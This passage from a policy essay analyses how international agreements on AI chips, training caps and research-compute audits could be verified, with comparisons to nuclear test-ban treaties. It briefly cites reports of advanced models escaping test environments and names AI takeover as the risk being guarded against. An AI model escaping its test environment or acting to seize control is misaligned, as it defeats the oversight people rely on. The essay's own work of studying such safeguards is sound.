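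Chips also have far more civilian uses than warheads. The 1963 treaty could prohibit peaceful nuclear explosions with little harm to civilian activity, and START I did not restrict anything that hospitals or businesses used. A ceiling on chips would affect many people who have no connection with dangerous AI. Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay (2026) adds that governments made nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies with strong commercial incentives build most AI. Nuclear materials are also easier to track than the components of AI.

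The same essay argues that this comparison makes nuclear arms control look more successful than it was. It also notes that AI has had no event comparable to the use of nuclear weapons in 1945. Reports that advanced models escaped from test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but according to the essay, such incidents probably cannot sustain political pressure for long. By contrast, supporters of the 1963 treaty could point to radioactive fallout, which affected people everywhere.

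Better technology weakened the nuclear limits too, but more slowly. A common approximation for the power of a warhead to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is:

**destructive power ∝ yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²**

Halving the distance by which a missile misses its target makes it four times as effective, the same gain as raising the yield eightfold. A 150-kiloton warhead on the more accurate missile would match a 1,200-kiloton warhead on the older one. Van der Vink and Paine observe that better accuracy made large tests less important, and so made the threshold less valuable. Such improvements usually came with new generations of missiles, years apart. If training methods improve threefold a year, they produce an eightfold gain in less than two years.

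### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Mark Daley argues that verifying AI agreements can be self-defeating. Each added measure gives the other side more assurance but may also reveal strategically valuable information. If the parties limit what inspectors can see, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents can use it to demand more inspections. Better AI makes both problems harder because, although it helps inspectors detect violations, it also helps them infer secrets from innocent-looking data.

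Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network records, and data on how heavily the chips are used. They could learn from these how quickly the other country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work, and how often a laboratory runs experiments. They could also store the records and analyse them later with more capable AI. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what left the site. He accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

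Daley uses the 1963 dispute as an example, arguing that the Soviet figure of three annual inspections and the American figure of seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. That fits the Soviet figure, which barely changed until Khrushchev withdrew it. The American figure had a firmer technical basis, since Washington reduced its demand as it learned more about detection. But the failure over underground tests supports Daley's main point, because the parties could not agree on the one category that required foreign inspectors.

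The threshold treaty supports his warning about domestic opponents. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements because they did not want further limits on testing. A former Pentagon official described the hope that long discussions of CORRTEX would delay a comprehensive ban. In that case, more precise verification would not have brought agreement sooner, because the people demanding it did not want one.

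The later history is more encouraging. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Reagan administration, which had rejected the threshold treaty over verification, began negotiating new protocols in 1987. Within a few years, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had argued over a handful of inspections, let each other's technicians place instruments a few metres from a nuclear bomb. The instruments had improved, but better political relations probably mattered more.

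New START is the best evidence that inspectors can sometimes learn what they need without seeing much else. They counted the warheads on a missile while a cover over each one hid its design. Inspectors enforcing a stock limit on AI chips could similarly count chips without examining the software. These inspections would still reveal how much compute a country had and where it was, but the United States and Russia exchanged comparable information about their missiles for decades. Daley's argument applies much better to a training cap, because inspectors have to establish what the chips computed, which is also what the owner most wants to hide.

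## Agreements that combine stock limits with training caps

When arms agreements limited only nuclear tests or only missile launchers, states built up whatever the agreements left out. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by limiting both chips and training runs. The training cap would restrict how a party uses its permitted chips, and the chip limit would contain the damage if the party broke the cap.

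Under the assumptions used earlier for breakout times, a state with a million chips could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP about 10 weeks after deciding to break a training cap. A ceiling of 100,000 chips, with no new supply, would lengthen this to about 11 months. The ceiling alone would cause the same delay, but without a cap the run would be legal, so other governments would have no grounds to intervene while it was under way.

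### The shortest time to reach a cap

How well the two limits fit together depends on a simple ratio:

**shortest time to reach the cap = run cap ÷ permitted facility rate**

*A Narrow Path* would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and facilities faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The fastest legal facility would need 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach the training cap with every chip running at its peak rate without a break. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need almost eight years. The proposal's oversight thresholds for training and speed are both a hundred times lower than its bans, so a facility at the speed threshold would also need 3.2 years at peak rate to reach the training threshold.

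If Aguirre's speed limit for running models, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, also applied to training clusters, a cluster at that limit could reach his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in only 116 days. His threshold for overseeing clusters, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, gives better protection. A cluster just below it would need 32 years to reach the cap, though it could reach his registration threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the ratio matters mainly for groups of chips too small to need monitoring. Using 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft's estimate of two years to reach 10²⁴ assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. The two-year figure is safer for planning because the treaty counts 8-bit operations in full and an evader would choose the faster format.

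| Hardware | Run | One site | Ten sites working together without losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest facility under *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 4 months |
| Cluster at Aguirre's speed limit for running models | 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days | 12 days |
| 16 unmonitored H100s (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 6 months |
| Declared data centre with 100,000 H100s (8-bit, 50% utilisation) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

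The ratio shows how far the hardware limit enforces the training cap. If it is several years, the hardware limit is nearly enough by itself, because inspectors would visit many times before the run finished and better methods would probably have made the run obsolete by then. If it is a few hours, the hardware limit gives almost no protection, and inspectors have to monitor what the chips compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows both cases, because it sets no maximum size for a declared data centre.

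Negotiators could also use the ratio to set the limits. Suppose inspectors need a year to detect a violation and governments need six months to stop it. To keep a facility from exceeding a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in those 18 months, the agreement would have to limit each facility to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak 8-bit rate of roughly 10,000 H100s. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be about 10 H100s.

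### When several sites work together

A facility limit does not restrict the number of facilities, so the full calculation is:

**shortest time = run cap ÷ (number of sites × rate per site × efficiency of joint work)**

If working jointly wasted half of their computation, ten facilities at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in under eight months, and a hundred would reach it in 23 days. A combined design therefore works best if it limits a party's total stock as well as the stock at each site. A party with 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total would need at least 116 days to reach the cap, however it arranged its chips.

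Scher and colleagues instead define chips that work together as one group, and would forbid parties to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to escape monitoring. They would also ban research on distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. These bans help preserve the ratio by keeping joint work inefficient and individual chips slow. However, developers can already train models over ordinary internet connections, and a ban on new research would not remove those methods.

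### A treaty with 120 days to gather the chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed timetable. The ban on large runs would apply as soon as the agreement entered into force. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared facility, and submit a register of chip types, quantities and locations. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours. If there were too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could order a party to merge them.

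The best feature of this design is that a data centre's operator must switch off its chips if inspectors cannot establish that the data centre is obeying the rules. Likewise, if inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. This gives parties a reason to cooperate, because they would lose the use of their hardware if they made verification impossible.

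The ban would begin up to four months before inspectors knew where all the chips were. In 120 days, 1,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak rate could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, so smaller sites are the main problem. Moving the chips could also take longer than finding them if governments had to build facilities to hold them.

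Scher and colleagues consider a tiered alternative, in which parties declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would help inspectors, who could begin with the sites easiest to check. But they warn that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips. An owner could divide a large site into several small ones before its deadline, so an agreement with tiers should freeze the location of all chips from the first day.

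If a new training method made the thresholds unsafe, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change, and the thresholds could return to levels that the technical staff considered dangerous.

The draft also treats factories more strictly than chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making equipment would require agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues point out that chips last only a few years, but a country that built factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for a long time.

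### Production quotas with limits inside the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine restrictions built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal controls such as production quotas. They argue that the system would fail if any of the three were missing. Governments would set the rules first. Hardware mechanisms and checks on buyers would then block most violations in advance, and audits would look for the rest. They compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money from wages and auditors check the accounts later.

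With the hardware mechanisms, the chip itself would stop a violation. They include a ceiling on FLOP, licences that an authority must renew, locks that let a chip run only approved models, and fixed groups of chips that cannot connect to others.

A training cap is difficult to enforce this way because it applies to a whole run, while the mechanism sits in a single chip. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 10²¹ FLOP from each. An H100 at half its peak rate performs that many operations in 12 days, whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A limit on each chip's operations would therefore interrupt ordinary services unless the authority kept renewing the licence, and the authority would need to know what the chip had been doing before it renewed. Fixed groups would help more, since chips that cannot communicate outside their group cannot take part in a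 large run.

The quota would also slow the spread of the hardware mechanisms, because existing chips lack them and chips with them would have to come mainly from new production. If the quota allowed 4 million H100-equivalents a year, replacing a stock of 20 million would take five years. A higher quota would spread the mechanisms faster, but the total stock would grow unless owners gave up an old chip for each new one. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose a figure for the quota, and they accept that the hardware mechanisms are not all ready for use.

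### Plan A and a growing stock of chips

Plan A would begin with a very strict training cap and end with very little restriction on hardware. After making a deal in 2029, the United States and China would declare their chips and pause all new training, while data centres continued to run existing models. A pause is easier to verify than a numerical cap because any training would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to measure the size of a run.

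Training would resume after the countries negotiated rules for it. The main rule, which the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency", would require companies to publish their AI research so that other countries could examine it and object to dangerous methods. Dozens of companies around the world could then catch up with the leaders.

The two countries would track their chips, but the number of chips would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Suppose a training run would take one country 100 days in 2029 using all its compute. If its compute grew at the same rate as the total, the same run would take one day in 2033 and about 15 minutes in 2040. The hardware would no longer cause any useful delay, and the agreement would depend on transparency, monitoring and the threat to destroy data centres.

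Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that the growth in data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious danger, verification is reliable, and the threat of destruction is reliable. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three held would be about half. On verification, Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but no inspection has tested that judgement. If the deal broke down and the chips survived, the result could be the very fast intelligence explosion that Forethought warns about.

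The plan allows this risk rather than requiring a complete pause, partly on the grounds that even a well-run pause could collapse within a decade or so and restart the race under worse conditions. This argument is strongest if a pause would produce little safety research. If researchers could make good use of the time without more powerful models, keeping the hardware limited would be the safer choice.

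### Limiting how much compute goes into research

Another proposal would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than the number of chips or the size of a run. Dean and Larsen suggested in November 2026 that companies limit this "capabilities research" to 15 per cent of their compute from January 2027. The limit would cover experiments and data generation as well as training.

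To show compliance, a company would log every job on its chips, as Dean and Larsen describe. The log would record how many chip-hours the job took, which person or AI agent started it, which data it used, and whether customers' conversations later went into training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide which jobs were capabilities research, and work that advanced both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research.

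The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample, weighted toward larger projects, of about 30 projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the result.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
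| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, customers get more than twice as much compute as before, whereas a stock limit would probably leave them with less. The burden would fall mostly on the company's future models.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the 15 per cent ceiling would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or the stricter halt that MIRI proposes. They published the idea quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

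A percentage ceiling on research compute also allows more research as a company buys more chips. If the company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the growth rate of chip sales, 15 per cent of it would equal the original 66 per cent after about 19 months. The company would then have as much research compute as it had before the ceiling, though still less than it could have had without one. Adding a stock limit would keep research compute at its reduced level.

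Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest stricter figures in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), with at least 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so auditors would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. A company could still use the safety compute to improve its models, but its competitors would benefit too.

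A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, also favours a hard limit on research compute. It argues that taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training all have significant drawbacks. A limit on research compute is harder to define than a training cap or a stock limit, but it more directly targets the activity that worries these authors, since it leaves companies free to serve customers.

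### What an audit could miss

Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. They have argued for this figure but not tested it on a company.

If the error were 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than the limit. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the error would equal roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their peak rate, these could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months. An audit with this accuracy could still slow a company's research considerably, but it could not assure a rival government that the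 company was not secretly doing a large training run.

Dean and Larsen identify seven ways to attack the process, most of which target the logs. They are particularly worried about two others, in which a company uses compute outside the audit or labels capabilities research as something else. Both could happen without an outright lie, since a company may buy results from a firm that the rules do not cover, and a team under pressure to meet the limit may choose the most convenient label.

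They would therefore make companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. The statement would first appear in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where a false one could bring serious penalties. Executives might still lie, and employees might hide work from them, but the threat of penalties would give directors a strong reason to investigate their own company.

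### Why hidden chips defeat every layer

Combining several verification methods offers less protection if they can all miss the same violations. If three independent checks each caught 80 per cent of violations, fewer than 1 per cent would escape all three. But chip counts, workload monitoring and compute audits all apply only to chips that inspectors know about. If a secret data centre had a 30 per cent chance of remaining undiscovered, a party that used it would have at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping every check, and adding a fourth check on the known chips would not reduce that chance.

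Lifland argues that nearly all proposals for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, require auditors to confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that no other compute exists. This applies even to rules about safety measures, because a company could ignore those rules on hidden chips.

An error in the chip register can also undermine the checks on training runs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s but declares 95,000. Auditors could account for every hour of work on the declared chips and correctly report that each run on them was legal. The other 5,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours, though they would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷. A combined agreement with a high training cap can therefore tolerate register errors that would make a low cap unenforceable.

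Some measures are more independent. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a secret project even if nobody had found its chips. A production limit reduces the number of new chips that anyone can divert. At the late-2025 rate of about 50,000 H100-equivalents a day, if 1 per cent of output were diverted, about 180,000 a year would go missing. If governments cut production by nine-tenths, the same share would be about 18,000. A production limit would not help with chips that had disappeared before the agreement.

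Chip counts, workload checks and audits would also all end at once if a political breakdown led a government to expel inspectors. A small stock of chips would still slow that government down until it obtained more. This is the main reason to include a hardware limit even in an agreement whose workload monitoring works well.

Each added layer also exposes more secrets, a risk Mark Daley warned about in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks). Governments might accept a chip register or job logs alone but refuse the two together.

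### Caps first or chip tracking first

Governments could cap training runs before they can track chips, or spend several years building a tracking system before they restrict anything. Either order allows something that would be hard to reverse.

If the training cap came before the stock limit, companies would keep buying chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock would be about six times as large after two years. A state that could previously have completed a forbidden run in 29 days might then do it in under five. Many of the new chips would also have left the factory unrecorded, and inspectors would have to search for them later.

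If tracking came first, the chips would be easier to control, but training would continue unrestricted. At the past growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run would be 25 times as big after two years. Governments could later forbid further runs, but the models already trained would remain. If one of them could already automate AI research, a training cap would no longer be enough.

| Step | How soon it could begin | Main cost | Reversibility |
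|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap at known companies | Weeks | Better models that companies do not build | Easy, but capabilities may jump afterwards |
| Audited compute shares | Months | Staff, and exposure of company secrets | Easy; governments can change the percentages |
| Chip register and consolidation | Days for large sites, months for smaller ones | Moving chips and revealing their locations | Parties can leave, but rivals keep the information |
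| Production limit | Once inspectors are in the factories | Less compute and higher prices | Factories can restart, but the lost output takes time to replace |
| Dismantling chips | After a reliable count | Loss of working hardware | Slow and expensive |

A cap is quick to introduce within one country. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require its companies to slow down today with little preparation. They would begin with a temporary pause, which is the simplest rule to enforce. Next would come either minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, or a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only after it is, say, nine months old. The last and most difficult step would be a limit on risk, such as 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent over a year, with independent assessors deciding whether each company met it.

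They would start with American rules and extend them abroad as soon as possible. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly China would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might reach the frontier only about six months after an American halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about a partial slowdown, estimating that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead.

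The two estimates concern different policies, and under a complete halt, even slow progress would eventually put China in the lead. ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports a temporary national cap while governments negotiate, but they would still need to reach an agreement.

Companies could act before governments do, but American competition law makes this risky. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. An existing law that protects joint research would only partly help, so companies would probably need government support or a new exemption.

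Fist and colleagues would wait longer before restricting anything. Governments would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and would intervene only if it were reached. This avoids a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but it requires a reliable way to recognise the danger. Fist and colleagues say their approach will be impossible unless governments prepare now.

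Rival states could take a still weaker first step by declaring large training runs without limiting them. War on the Rocks argues that this could appeal to both the United States and China if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to warn its rival. Declarations would not slow anyone down, but they would let inspectors practise their methods at low cost.

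Governments could adopt a high training cap immediately, start registering new chips at the same time, and lower the cap as inspectors became able to find smaller sites. A high cap needs little tracking, because a run above 10²⁷ FLOP takes a large site that inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. If inspectors could reliably find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents within a year, the largest hidden run would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they could find every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the largest would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This approach would succeed only if hidden sites could not work together and better algorithms did not make smaller runs dangerous before governments lowered the cap.
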